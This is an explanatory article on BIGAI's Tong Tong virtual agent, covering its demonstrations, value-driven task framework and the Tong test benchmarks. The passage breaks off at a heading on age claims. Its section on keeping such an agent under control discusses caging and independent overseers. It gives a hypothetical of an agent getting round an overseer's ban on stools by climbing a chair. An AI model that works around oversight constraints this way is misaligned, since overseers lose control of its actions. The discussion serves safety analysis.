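# Tong Tong: the virtual child built by the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

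## What did BIGAI show in January 2024, and what has become of it?

Tong Tong (通通) is a computer program that perceives and acts through a simulated little girl in a virtual world. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) first showed her publicly in January 2024 and calls her the world's first general intelligent agent. The institute says she has her own values and sets her own tasks. Its director, the computer scientist Zhu Songchun, presents her as a prototype for an approach to general intelligence that does not depend on ever larger language models. BIGAI announced a second version in March 2025 and a third in March 2026.

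Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the open-ended range of tasks a person can, rather than only one task such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Many companies hope to reach it through large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are built on these models. An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a body, either a robot's or a simulated one. To deal with spilled milk, for example, it has to look for a towel instead of just answering in text as a chatbot would. A language model can also control a body, so an AI system can be both.

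"Small data, big task" is Zhu's slogan for systems that learn from few examples and then manage many open-ended tasks, roughly as a child who has opened a few doors can open most others. Its opposite is "big data, small task", which uses a great many examples to teach one narrow skill. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu writes that he has argued for moving from the second approach to the first since 2010. The slogan is largely a turn against his own earlier work, as he also writes that he and his colleagues pioneered the data-driven approach from the early 1990s at Harvard, Brown and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

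### BIGAI and its director

In 2020 the South China Morning Post reported that Peking University was working with the city of Beijing and the central government on a new, separate AI institute, and that Zhu would help set it up. BIGAI opened late that year as a non-profit. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* names the Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology as its backers. BIGAI describes itself in its *About Us* as affiliated with Peking University, Tsinghua University and other Chinese universities. Zhu started special undergraduate classes in general AI at both universities in 2021, and BIGAI and Peking University founded a state key laboratory together in 2023, according to BIGAI's July 2026 brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards general artificial intelligence").

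Other Chinese laboratories also work towards AGI, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found none besides BIGAI that openly took it as its only mission. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* reports that Zhu, when addressing state bodies, has compared the project to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. According to the full CSET study, BIGAI has chosen not to build the very largest language models.

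Zhu comes from Ezhou in Hubei province. Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu* lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China in 1991 and a Harvard doctorate in 1996. He used statistical methods in computer vision, the part of AI that works out what is in an image. In 1996 he and Alan Yuille published an algorithm for dividing a picture into its regions. UCLA's *Statistics professors paper stands test of time* credits it as the first to link statistical models of images to partial differential equations for that purpose. According to the biography in Zhu's *A Cognitive Architecture for Human-Robot Collaborations*, he joined UCLA in 2002 and won the Marr Prize, one of the field's main awards, in 2003. In 2005 he founded the Lotus Hill Research Institute in Ezhou. UCLA's *Teaching Computers to See* (2017) says its main job was to collect images and label what each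 one contains so that programs can learn from them. A feature in the journal *Science* in March 2025 calls the result the world's first large-scale annotated image dataset. BIGAI helped fund or otherwise supported that feature, which it reprints in *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* ("*Science* reports a Chinese team's AGI breakthrough"), so the "first" is best read as the institute's own claim. According to the feature, Zhu came to think that big datasets and specialised learning models would not be enough for true intelligence. He left UCLA for Beijing in 2020, after 28 years in the United States.

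### The exhibition of 28 and 29 January 2024

BIGAI showed Tong Tong at its Frontiers of General Artificial Intelligence Technology Exhibition in Beijing. The main press account is the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. The International Astronautical Federation's *AI child unveiled by award winning Chinese scientist in Beijing* is a copy of it, so the two count as one source.

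Visitors could interact with Tong Tong. In one scene, she straightened a crooked picture frame without being told to. If the frame was too high for her, she first found a stool, also without help. Fetching a stool doesn't tidy anything and makes sense only as a step towards straightening the frame. Unless a designer scripted the sequence beforehand, the system had to detect that the frame was out of reach and work out how to reach it.

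In another scene, somebody spilled milk, and Tong Tong found a towel and wiped it up. The newspaper takes this as a sign that she can interpret human intentions. The scene doesn't seem to support that, because a program designed to clean up spills would do the same whatever the person intended.

According to the newspaper report, Tong Tong straightened the frame "when programmed to like things tidy". This matters for BIGAI's claim about values, because the preference came from people. The agent may have worked out for itself that the frame was out of order and that straightening it would help. If it can do the same with rooms and messes its designers never prepared, it has a real ability, though a narrower one than having values of its own. The newspaper does not report the number of attempts or failures, or whether visitors could introduce their own mess, which would have been the simplest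 way to tell a general ability from a rehearsed scene.

At the time, BIGAI claimed that Tong Tong could do much more than tidy. In a video quoted by the South China Morning Post, the institute said that she learns autonomously, "has her own joy, anger and sorrow", has a mind and knows right from wrong. Visitors could not have confirmed the claims about emotions, a mind or morality by watching her straighten a picture. Learning is easier to check, but only by comparing what she could do before and after some experience, and the press report describes no such comparison. The newspaper also said that her behaviour and abilities were at the level of a child of three or four. That figure comes from the Tong test, BIGAI's own test of general intelligence, which was on show at the same exhibition. In his ICLR abstract, Zhu repeats the age and calls her a "self-conscious agent", which the reported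 scenes do not justify.

### A simulation, and a name that means "general"

Zhu describes Tong Tong as a digital agent, a little girl who lives and learns in simulated environments with realistic physics, but many reports wrongly call her a robot. DailyAI's *Chinese researchers unveil a robot toddler named "Tong Tong"* (2024) makes the error in its headline, though the article explains a few lines later that she exists only inside a simulation. Chinese outlets and officials have made the same mistake. In March 2025 China Youth Daily ran a short item by Yin, Lu and Li (2025), *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End*, and a year later the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) called her a humanoid robot. BIGAI also builds software for robots out of the same project, which probably helps the mistake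 persist.

The name Tong Tong comes from *tong* (通), the first character of *tongyong*, the Chinese word for "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Zhu doubled the syllable to make a child's nickname. The character is also BIGAI's logo, drawn so that the letters A, G and I appear inside it. BIGAI says the "i" stands for Nüwa, the goddess who made human beings in Chinese myth. Chinese texts often introduce the virtual child as "the little girl Tong Tong", and many English reports mistake "Little Girl" for a translation of her name. BIGAI has encouraged the confusion by printing "LittleGirl" as her English label.

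### Later versions

BIGAI presented Tong Tong to the press on 17 April 2024, an announcement Yan (2024) covered for China Daily in *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure*. Ten days later the institute demonstrated her live at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing. She was apparently much the same agent as in January. Zhu still compared her to a child of three or four, and he and BIGAI named only prospective uses, including smart homes, health management and education. The Beijing Municipal Government likewise wrote in *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) that she could later be joined to robots.

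Some accounts date version 2.0 of Tong Tong to this showing. Readers probably took the number from the April announcement, which mentions TongOS2.0 and TongPL2.0, the operating system and programming language that BIGAI built for her.

Version 2.0 appeared on 29 March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum. Yin and colleagues list its advances as better reasoning, better conversation and more realistic behaviour, and put her cognitive level at that of a child of five or six. Global Times (2025) reports the same new level but gives her starting level as two to three, a year below BIGAI's 2024 figure, which implies a larger jump than the institute had claimed. Zhu told the forum that the system could serve as a "brain" for robots.

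A month later, in April 2025, BIGAI launched a robot platform based on that idea. Its brochure calls it the Tong Brain (通脑), and Beijing government pages call it the Tongzhi Brain. Its decision-making part is meant to let a robot take in its surroundings, remember them, reason about the task and choose what to do. A second part is meant to turn that choice into coordinated motion. The best-documented result so far concerns movement. In March 2026 BIGAI presented OmniXtreme, a control method with which humanoid robots perform backflips and martial-arts kicks. The developers first train separate "expert" controllers for different movements, then combine them in further training that takes account of how real motors behave. The Beijing Municipal Government reports a success rate above 90 per cent across a variety of highly dynamic movements. This is a considerable feat of engineering, but it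 is not evidence about Tong Tong's values.

Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2026, again at the Zhongguancun Forum. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026) had announced it as "TongAgents 3.0", to appear alongside the robot engine. The name is a little confusing because BIGAI's brochure describes TongAgents as a workshop for making industry software and lists the child under a line called TongAI.

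The fullest account of what changed is *全球首个通用智能人"通通"3.0版亮相* ("Version 3.0 of the world's first general intelligent agent, Tong Tong, makes its debut"), by the Science and Technology Daily reporter He Liang (2026). Zhu claimed breakthroughs in cognitive, social and spatial intelligence after three years of work. He Liang writes that in long conversations Tong Tong now keeps to a coherent set of values and can steer the talk according to her own personality. BIGAI trains her in an "AI town" with a hundred or more detailed indoor scenes and a city-sized outdoor area. She is also designed to seek out knowledge by using a search engine, reading and watching videos. A main learning process passes learning tasks to other modules, which then start a round of study. Wu Yu, an engineer at the institute, said that the system displays its reasoning from start to finish, and that this removes the root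 cause of "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact. He Liang reports no test of that claim. Visible reasoning makes errors easier to find, but it can still start from a false belief.

Despite these advances, He Liang still puts version 3.0 at the mental level of a child of five or six, the same as version 2.0 a year earlier. The researchers had expected her to reach the full level of a six-year-old by the end of 2025, but the July 2026 brochure still says "five to six". It is unclear from the announcements whether the scale is too coarse to register the advances, whether they are in things it does not score, or whether they are smaller than they seemed at the launch.

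Outsiders have had little chance to test Tong Tong themselves. They have seen her at exhibitions and forums, but none of the launch announcements offers a download, a trial account or access for independent researchers. In December 2025, BIGAI published TongSIM, a simulation platform for training and testing embodied agents, as open source. Other laboratories can run their own experiments in it, but it does not give them access to Tong Tong.

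The closest thing to outside use of Tong Tong is commercial software. In its brochure, BIGAI describes Tong Tong as taking on a career as a "professional" and lists agents at work in more than 20 industries. BIGAI says one agent serves over 100 schools and makes lesson preparation 40 per cent more efficient. Another provides learning services to more than 1.48 million China Telecom users, and a third uses sound to detect leaks of molten metal at six aluminium companies, with a stated accuracy above 90 per cent. The brochure does not explain how these figures were obtained, or how much of the simulated girl, including her values and self-set tasks, is present in a program such as the leak detector.

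## How is Tong Tong meant to turn values into tasks?

Tong Tong is supposed to act on goals that come from her values, not from commands as in an ordinary program. BIGAI has explained this idea in some detail but has disclosed very little about the software that implements it.

### The CUV framework

Zhu describes every intelligent agent by three components. C is the cognitive architecture, which the agent uses to reason, decide and learn. U is a set of "potential functions", which represent the agent's skills and its understanding of how the physical and social world works. V is a set of "value functions", which score states of the world by how much the agent prefers them. For example, U includes the knowledge that a picture frame turns when pushed, and V includes a preference for the frame to be straight. In its brochure, BIGAI calls V the "heart" (心) and U the "principle" (理), and wants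 the heart to drive the principle, meaning that the agent's values should decide what it does with its knowledge.

In his ICLR abstract, Zhu defines AGI systems as points in a joint (C, U, V) space. An agent's architecture (C), skills (U) and values (V) together determine its point. Two copies of Tong Tong that differed only in how much they liked tidiness would have the same C and U but different V. If one of them learned to open a new kind of door, her U would change and she would move to another point. The *Science* feature that BIGAI reprinted mentions using the space this way to describe how agents learn and reflect on themselves.

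Neither the abstract nor the feature gives units for the space or a way to measure the distance between two points in it. Without those, nobody can use the space to calculate how far Tong Tong is from a human child. For now, the space is closer to a list of what a designer has to specify than to working mathematics.

### BIGAI's five marks of AGI

BIGAI's definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-authored, lists five features that a generally intelligent system should have.

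The first is the ability to perform infinitely many tasks. They argue that if 100 tasks are too few to make a system general, 101 are too few as well, and so on for any number. This argument is weak, because the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap of sand. But it is reasonable to require a general system to cope with tasks that nobody listed in advance.

The second is self-generated tasks. The example given is a household helper that should, without being told, comfort a crying baby or save a hundred-dollar bill lying near spilled coffee from being thrown away with the mess. The third is value alignment, which means the values behind these tasks match those of human society. A helper that hands sharp scissors to a small child who asks for them is obedient but badly aligned. The fourth is causal understanding, and the fifth is embodiment, in either a physical or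 a virtual body.

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) gives a shorter list of requirements for AGI: unlimited tasks, new tasks, a value system that underpins them, and a model of the world. It requires only that an agent have a value system, whereas Peng and colleagues require values like ours. Under their definition, a machine that could do everything a person can but did not have such values would not count as AGI. This makes safety part of the definition of intelligence, while most other definitions treat the two separately.

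Peng and colleagues propose five levels of values, which range from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. They base these levels on psychological theories of human motivation, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Shalom Schwartz's survey of values.

### From values to causality to behaviour

Peng and colleagues call the route from a preference to an action the "value-causality-behavior chain", and illustrate it with a hungry monkey. Hunger is the value, and it produces the goal of getting bananas to eat. Causality limits how the monkey can reach that goal. It can't jump two metres straight up, so it climbs the tree. Similarly, a liking for tidiness creates the task of tidying a messy table, and physical laws determine how the items can be stacked without falling over.

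To make this precise, they define a task as a pair:

T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Here φ_initial is the set of states in which the task can start, and φ_target is the set of states that count as having finished it. They define each set by a list of conditions:

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here, s is a state of the whole environment, each f_i measures one feature of that state, t_i is the value that feature must have, and k is the number of features that matter. For a crooked picture frame, the tilt in degrees might be the only feature needed. The starting set then contains every state in which the tilt is, say, 10, and the target set contains every state in which it is 0. The definition uses sets because a room almost never returns to exactly the same state, and other details, such as whether the curtains are open, don't affect whether the frame is straight.

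Features can also be social. Peng and colleagues include an agent's beliefs about the world, expressed as probabilities, so telling a parent where to find a lost toy counts as a task even though no object moves.

The tilt of the frame is an example of a fluent, a property of a scene that can change over time. The designers track fluents with a parse graph, a structured description of a scene's parts and how they relate in space, in time and by cause and effect. A graph of a kitchen might contain a table, a cup on the table, and the fact that turning on the tap fills a cup held under it. Every possible combination of fluent values is a point in what the paper calls "fluent space", and a task is a move from one point to another, such as from an empty cup to a full one. A program can also use the graph to split a task into subtasks, such as getting the cup to the tap.

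Picking pairs of points in this way yields endless tasks, but nearly all of them are not worth doing. For example, moving a cup one millimetre to the left is a valid task under the definition. An agent therefore needs a way to tell which changes are worth making, which V provides.

### How this differs from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the "value" of a state is the total reward the program can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy, or way of choosing actions. Peng and colleagues say their values differ because they cover the whole fluent space and do not depend on a particular task or goal. An agent can prefer blue to red, or cooperation to competition, whatever it is doing.

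BIGAI's approach differs from reinforcement learning, but less than it sounds. A rule that scores states directly, before anyone has chosen a policy, is close to the reward in reinforcement learning, and a researcher can set that reward to favour tidiness in every situation. BIGAI mainly adds the choice to score broad, lasting, human-like preferences instead of points in one game. Peng and colleagues accept that the agent acts to maximise its values in both cases.

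### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and is not BIGAI's algorithm. Suppose an agent is in a room with a crooked frame, a puddle of milk and a toy a child has dropped. It assigns a value to each possible improvement, subtracts an amount for the time and effort required, and starts with the task that has the highest result.

| Possible task | Worth | Cost | Worth minus cost |
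|---|---|---|---|
| Straighten the frame | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wipe up the milk | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fetch the toy | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent wipes up the milk first. Once the floor is clean, more wiping would gain nothing, so the agent moves on to the frame and then the toy. If the toy's worth is tripled from 2 to 6, fetching it comes to 5.5, and the agent does that first. The order changes only because V has changed, since the agent's skills and the room are the same as before.

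The stool in the January 2024 demonstration follows from the causal part of the chain. Suppose the frame hangs at 150 cm and the agent can reach only 110 cm. If it knows that standing on an object adds the object's height to its reach, it can look for one at least 40 cm high that will bear its weight. A 45 cm stool would extend its reach to 155 cm, so putting the stool below the frame becomes a subtask. Straightening the frame had a net value of 2, so the agent should fetch the stool only if the extra work reduces that value by less than 2.

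### Are these "her own values"?

In the example, the user never names a task. The agent notices the milk, compares it with the other jobs and makes a plan, so it's fair to say that it generated the task itself. But whoever wrote the numbers in the "worth" column decided that milk matters more than toys. The values are the agent's own in the sense that they are stored inside it and it acts on them without further orders, as a thermostat does with its set temperature, though a thermostat can't plan.

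BIGAI proposes that an agent can also learn values from people. Peng and colleagues write that designers can define some value functions in advance, for instance by giving human safety a high value, and then adjust them using people's feedback. An agent might also use examples of what people prefer to learn values that nobody wrote down. The researchers expect the agent to need only limited contact with people because its designers will have given it the same basic dimensions of value that humans have. The South China Morning Post reported that Tong Tong can keep improving her values through exploration and interaction with people.

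This weakens the objection. Children get many of their values from their parents, and we still call those values their own. In the example, the toy's worth could rise from 2 to 6 because the child smiled each time the agent brought it, with no programmer involved. But an onlooker would see the same behaviour if a programmer had typed in the 6. BIGAI would have to publish Tong Tong's value functions as they changed to settle which happened in her case. Even if they showed that she had learned the value, her designers would still have chosen the dimensions and her learning rule. Ma and colleagues are fairly open about this in *Brain in a Vat*, where new tasks arise from a predefined value system.

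### What BIGAI has disclosed about the software

Yan reported that BIGAI trained Tong Tong with TongOS and TongPL, the institute's own operating system and programming language. BIGAI says on its website that TongOS schedules perception modules and combines their results, plans tasks, and handles communication between people, machines and objects. According to the brochure, TongOS also works with concepts such as intention, value and task, and spreads its computing over remote servers and local devices.

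The website describes TongPL as an attempt to build a Turing-complete language for tasks, actions, values, logic and uncertainty. A Turing-complete language can express any computation, given enough time and memory. Almost every general-purpose programming language can do this, so the interesting idea is writing values and tasks directly into the language. BIGAI says in the brochure that TongPL can discover tasks autonomously and break them into parts.

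None of these descriptions includes a sample program, any of Tong Tong's value functions or a specification of the language. Readers can't tell which of her preferences the designers wrote by hand and which she learned, or how she weighs one against another.

BIGAI also doesn't say whether Tong Tong contains a language model. According to the brochure, she combines neural networks, probabilistic reasoning and symbolic logic in one loop, which could include one. It would be a little surprising if an agent that holds long conversations in 2026 did not use one. That wouldn't make her a chatbot, since a language model could handle her speech while separate value functions chose her tasks. It would matter much more if the language model also chose her tasks.

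BIGAI has been more open about its simulation platform. In *TongSIM*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that outside researchers can use their own AI models to control a simulated body on the platform, while a mix of fixed rules and language models controls the background characters.

### Working agents that choose their own tasks

Two papers co-written by BIGAI researchers describe working agents of this general kind. Neither presents its agent as Tong Tong's software, but they are the best available guide to how such a design works in practice.

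The earlier one is the Desire-driven Autonomous Agent (D2A), from Wang, Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*. It runs in a text-based simulator and has 11 kinds of desire, each with a target level taken from a predefined map. A language model proposes activities, and the agent picks the one that would best satisfy its desires. The code is public on GitHub, in the repository *zfw1226/D2A*.

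The second agent, ValuePlanner, is much closer to the chain from value to causality to behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, tested it in a simulated TongSIM household with 94 objects. They took Schwartz's ten basic human values and adapted them to seven that make sense for somebody alone at home, including pleasure, achievement, bodily security and "stewardship", which means looking after the place. Each agent gets a persona, a list of seven weights for how much it cares about each value. The total value of a series of actions is

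ΔV(τ) = Σ_t wᵀ ΔV_t

where ΔV_t lists how much each of the seven values gains at step t, and w is the list of weights. Multiplying each gain by its weight and adding everything up gives one score. Changing w does what tripling the worth of the toy did in the example above.

ValuePlanner combines a language model with a classical planner. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, takes a description of the room and proposes subgoals that suit the persona. The same model, with different instructions, then criticises the proposal over several rounds. The planner uses explicit rules about what each action requires and changes to search for a series of actions that reaches each subgoal. If it finds none, the language model has to revise the subgoal. After each success, the language model reviews the remaining subgoals and merges them where it can.

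The researchers ran ten scenarios, combining five personas with two starting conditions, such as rested and exhausted. An agent that cared most about achievement slept first if it was exhausted. From the same starting point, a pleasure-lover turned to leisure and a "steward" cleaned. ValuePlanner reached an average value score of 17.08, against 11.91 for D2A, the best of the four rival methods. It also used about 16 types of action, while the rivals used 7 to 11. Its advantage was mostly in getting more done, because it followed its persona no more closely than the rivals did. It scored 0.80 on a measure of how well its behaviour matched the assigned weights, and they scored between 0.75 and 0.81.

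Another language model, a version of GPT-5, gave these scores, which is a reason for some caution. Zhang and colleagues also asked 13 people to compare pairs of runs, and the people's judgements agreed well with the model's. Most of the advantage seems to come from the rounds of criticism, since the score fell to 12.42 without them.

ValuePlanner shows that the general scheme can work: an agent with weighted values and no instructions can choose sensible things to do around a house. But the researchers had to supply the seven values, their weights and all the rules about objects, and the agent can't add to those rules. In the researchers' own example, it could not discover that a bowl can also serve as a lid. Its list of actions includes sitting on a chair but not standing on one, so it could not use a stool to reach a picture.

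In both agents, a language model turns values into tasks. This is the most awkward point for BIGAI, because Peng and colleagues had said that language models could not generate tasks driven by a value system. GPT-4.1 does it quite well when someone gives it a list of values and asks it to plan, though the claim may be true of a language model on its own.

### Keeping such an agent under control

An agent that sets its own tasks may set itself a harmful one. Zhu discussed this in 2023 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Their panel, announced in SafeAI's *Distinctive Voices*, was about AGI and its alignment with human interests. According to the *Science* feature, Russell asked how people could keep AGI agents in check. Zhu replied that developers could "gradually loosen the capability and value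 space of agents". They would start with an agent in a "cage", with narrow abilities and values, and give it more freedom as it proved safe. He compared this to self-driving cars, which began on specific roads. He added that people will be better able to control agents whose cognitive architecture they can represent explicitly and understand. The feature does not include Russell's response.

Zhu's plan assumes that good behaviour in the cage predicts good behaviour outside it. This is plausible for self-driving cars, because a car on a new road is still doing the same task. The assumption is harder to justify for an agent that invents its own tasks. Developers who watch it choose between a frame, a puddle and a toy can learn how it ranks those three, but not what it will do when a child asks for scissors. The plan also assumes that developers can read the agent's values. They can if they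 wrote the values down as numbers, but Peng and colleagues also allow for implicit values that the agent learns, and these may be as hard to inspect as the inside of any other neural network. Finally, the plan requires somebody to be able to put the agent back in the cage if a step turns out to be a mistake.

As a further safeguard, Peng and colleagues want systems independent of the agent to regulate the tasks it generates and the actions it takes, so that it follows the values of society and not those of a particular person or organisation. Zhu suggests in his ICLR abstract that morality and social norms emerge from the CUV framework and so offer a solution to AGI safety. If he were confident of that, separate systems would hardly be necessary. But the two ideas are compatible, and having both is safer than relying on norms to emerge.

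A separate overseer has to recognise a harmful task before the agent carries it out, so it must understand the situation about as well as the agent does. Suppose the overseer forbids the agent in the example to climb on stools because it might fall. Straightening the crooked frame is still worth 3, so the agent looks for something else at least 40 cm high and finds a chair. To prevent that, the overseer needs to recognise that climbing itself is the danger. Someone also has to decide what society's values are and write them into the overseer, which is the same problem the designers faced when they set the agent's own scores.

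## What evidence is there that she can do what is claimed?

BIGAI bases its case for Tong Tong's abilities mainly on the Tong test, which it designed. It has published the test's design and many scores for other developers' language models, but none for Tong Tong.

### How the Tong test scores an agent

Peng and colleagues divide ability into five dimensions: vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Values are a sixth dimension. Each dimension has five levels, and higher levels involve more complex tasks. The researchers based the ability levels on milestones in infant development, the judgement of AI experts and a review of how AI has progressed.

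Most tasks draw on several dimensions. Cleaning a table, in their example, might require vision at level 2, motor skill at level 3, reasoning at level 3 and values at level 2. An agent's level in each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete there, so its result is a vector of six numbers. A hypothetical agent might score 4 for vision, 5 for language, 3 for reasoning, 1 for motor skill, 2 for learning and 2 for values. It could discuss the dirty table very well but couldn't clean it, because its motor skill is below level 3.

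It is hard to tell why an agent failed a task. An agent that leaves the table dirty may have missed the crumbs, dropped the cloth or had no preference for a clean table. Testers can only find out which by setting other tasks that test sight, grip and preference separately. Six dimensions with five levels each also give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible results. Peng and colleagues accept that nobody can test every combination, and propose a limited set of representative tasks.

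The platform is meant to generate new scenes for every test so that agents can't memorise the answers. If an agent lacks an ability, the platform can supply it from a built-in library. This allows a language model without a body to take the test, but its score then depends partly on the quality of the supplied software.

The article is a proposal, published online in 2023 and in a journal issue in 2024. Peng and colleagues report no scores in it for Tong Tong or any other agent.

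### The cup at the edge of the table

To measure an agent's values, a tester has to see what it does without instructions. Peng and colleagues suggest putting it in a room where a cup stands too close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves the cup to a safer place unasked, they take this as a sign that it values safety.

But two different programs could pass. One predicts that the cup will fall and might hurt somebody, and gives a higher value to outcomes in which nobody gets hurt. The other contains a single rule: if a cup is within 5 cm of an edge, move it 20 cm inwards. Generating new rooms would not tell them apart as long as the danger is always a cup near an edge, since the rule works in every room.

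A test that changed the danger would be more informative. An agent that values safety should also move a knife from the edge, and should care much less about an empty paper cup above a thick carpet. If a toddler is heading for the stairs, it should leave the cup and go to the child. The program with the cup rule would ignore both the knife and the child, and would still move the paper cup.

A designer could write more rules, for knives and for toddlers, so no finite number of tests can prove that an agent has a general value. But each time the agent handles a danger its designers did not foresee, a list of special rules becomes a less likely explanation. This is a strong reason to have outsiders choose the dangers without telling the designers in advance. The picture frame and spilled milk of January 2024 have the same weakness as the cup.

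Peng and colleagues also suggest tests from psychology, including the mirror test of self-recognition. An experimenter secretly puts a dot on a child's face, and a child who looks in the mirror and touches the dot on her own face has recognised herself. The test is relevant to Zhu's description of Tong Tong as "self-conscious", but BIGAI has not published a result for her. Even a pass would be weak evidence, because a programmer could easily write a rule that makes her touch the dot.

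### Goertzel's objection

Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023) included a response from Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and the chief executive of SingularityNET. Goertzel thought the test was "fairly reasonable" for "human-capable AGI", but not for AGI in general. He doubted that a single decisive test would be meaningful for either, because general intelligence has many dimensions, people can measure them in many ways, and unfinished systems will be good at different ones. Unlike temperature, it is not a precisely defined quantity. He did see a use for standard tests, as long as people treat them as "useful tools to play with".

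The proposal addresses part of this fairly well by giving six numbers instead of a pass or fail, so the result for a system that talks well but moves badly shows both. Peng and colleagues also call their scoring method "one possible approach". They chose to focus on human abilities because they want machines that can take part in human life. They would presumably accept that a system that ran a power grid superbly but couldn't clear a table would do badly.

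The choice of dimensions is harder to defend, since another team might add memory or creativity and get a different picture of the same agent. Using six numbers may help answer Goertzel's objection, but BIGAI loses that benefit when it sums up Tong Tong in a single age.

### What other developers' models scored

The published results come largely from TongSIM, which Sun and colleagues describe as having 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor city. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had published one of its tests, which covers household tasks, three months earlier in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*. The test has eight types of task, based on what children learn to do between birth and the age of six.

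The researchers ran the test on seventeen language models that accept images as well as text, each controlling a simulated person. At every step, the model received three views of the room and a list of the names, colours and positions of objects. It replied with its reasoning and a command, such as to walk to the table or pick up a mug. In the researchers' sample task, the model has three minutes to prepare a dining table for three people. The prompt describes the model as "a young girl".

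Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best average, at 24.53 out of 100. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Best model | Best score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing gifts | GPT-5 | 69.06 | 69.06 |
| Counting objects | o3 | 54.00 | 36.00 |
| Setting tables | GPT-5 | 28.68 | 28.68 |
| Tidying rooms | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.22 | 16.00 |
| Building blocks | Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 12.50 | 3.75 |
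| Packing luggage | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 12.38 | 9.50 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | Grok 3 | 8.00 | 6.03 |
| Understanding buttons | Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 5.00 | 3.33 |

The models were much better at deciding which gift suits somebody than at putting objects in the right place. This fits BIGAI's view that skill with language does not bring skill in a physical world. It doesn't show that Tong Tong has the physical skill, because the full results don't include her. Tidying would be the obvious first thing to test her on, since she tidied at her first exhibition.

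The table has no row for a child either, and we can't tell how far a score of 24.53 is below a four-year-old's without giving four-year-olds the same tasks. Every task also starts with an instruction, so even a perfect score from Tong Tong wouldn't show that she can set herself household tasks, only that she can carry them out.

TongSIM includes human results for a simpler chore, finding and collecting paper balls scattered through several rooms. People always succeeded, while a program trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The program often got stuck among obstacles and had trouble moving between rooms.

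### The seating test

In a harder test on the same platform, the agent must seat a group of guests. *S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a town of 59 simulated residents in 11 families. Guests might want to see the television, sit near colleagues or avoid a relative they have quarrelled with. The agent interviews them, explores the room and then proposes a plan, which it can revise. The researchers make each puzzle by seating the guests at random and then giving them wishes that this arrangement satisfies, so there is always at least one perfect answer.

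Gemini-2.5-Pro again came first, with an average of 47.8 on 70 puzzles. The scoring formula heavily penalises partial success. Meeting half the wishes in a category scores about 7 points out of 100, and meeting three quarters scores about 45, so an average of 47.8 doesn't mean the model satisfied only half the wishes.

Three people tried ten of the puzzles, which took them 165 minutes on average. They scored 84.7, while Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 41.4 on the same ten. The gap was widest for wishes about the room, such as a view of the television, where people scored 90.6 and the model 36.3. People scored 77.9 and the model 51.0 for wishes about whom to sit with. Their scores were almost the same for keeping quarrelling guests apart.

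The researchers then gave three models perfect information about the room, so the models no longer had to work it out from images. On the full set of 70 puzzles, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score rose from 47.8 to 74.8, o3's from 43.1 to 79.8 and Doubao-1.5's from 28.3 to 75.5. Most of the models' original shortfall came from failing to see where things were. With perfect information, they could reason about the guests almost as well as people did. Poor vision is a less convincing explanation for the household results, because the models in those tests already had a list of object positions and still did badly at building with blocks.

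### Newer results

*Automatic Cognitive Task Generation for In-Situ Evaluation of Embodied Agents* (He, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) addresses the problem of producing endless test tasks. Its system has an agent explore an unfamiliar scene and turns what the agent records into tasks. It then makes more by exchanging parts of existing tasks, so that a search for an object by name can become a search by picture. It generated 87,876 tasks from ten scenes in two rounds. This is good progress towards a test that nobody can memorise. But the tasks are for testing agents, and the system has no values that would make any of them worth doing.

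BIGAI's *General Testing* reports that people averaged 74.74 on a test of this kind, o3 67.70 and GPT-5 60.76. People led the best model by about 7 points, compared with 43 in the seating test, so how far language models seem to lag depends heavily on which test BIGAI uses. He and colleagues still found the models surprisingly weak at basic perception and at understanding how to interact with things in three dimensions.

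All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. In late November 2026, BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* still ranked Gemini-2.5-Pro first for household tasks, with the same score of 24.53. Developers have released considerably stronger models than those tested, so the scores are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

### The claims about her age

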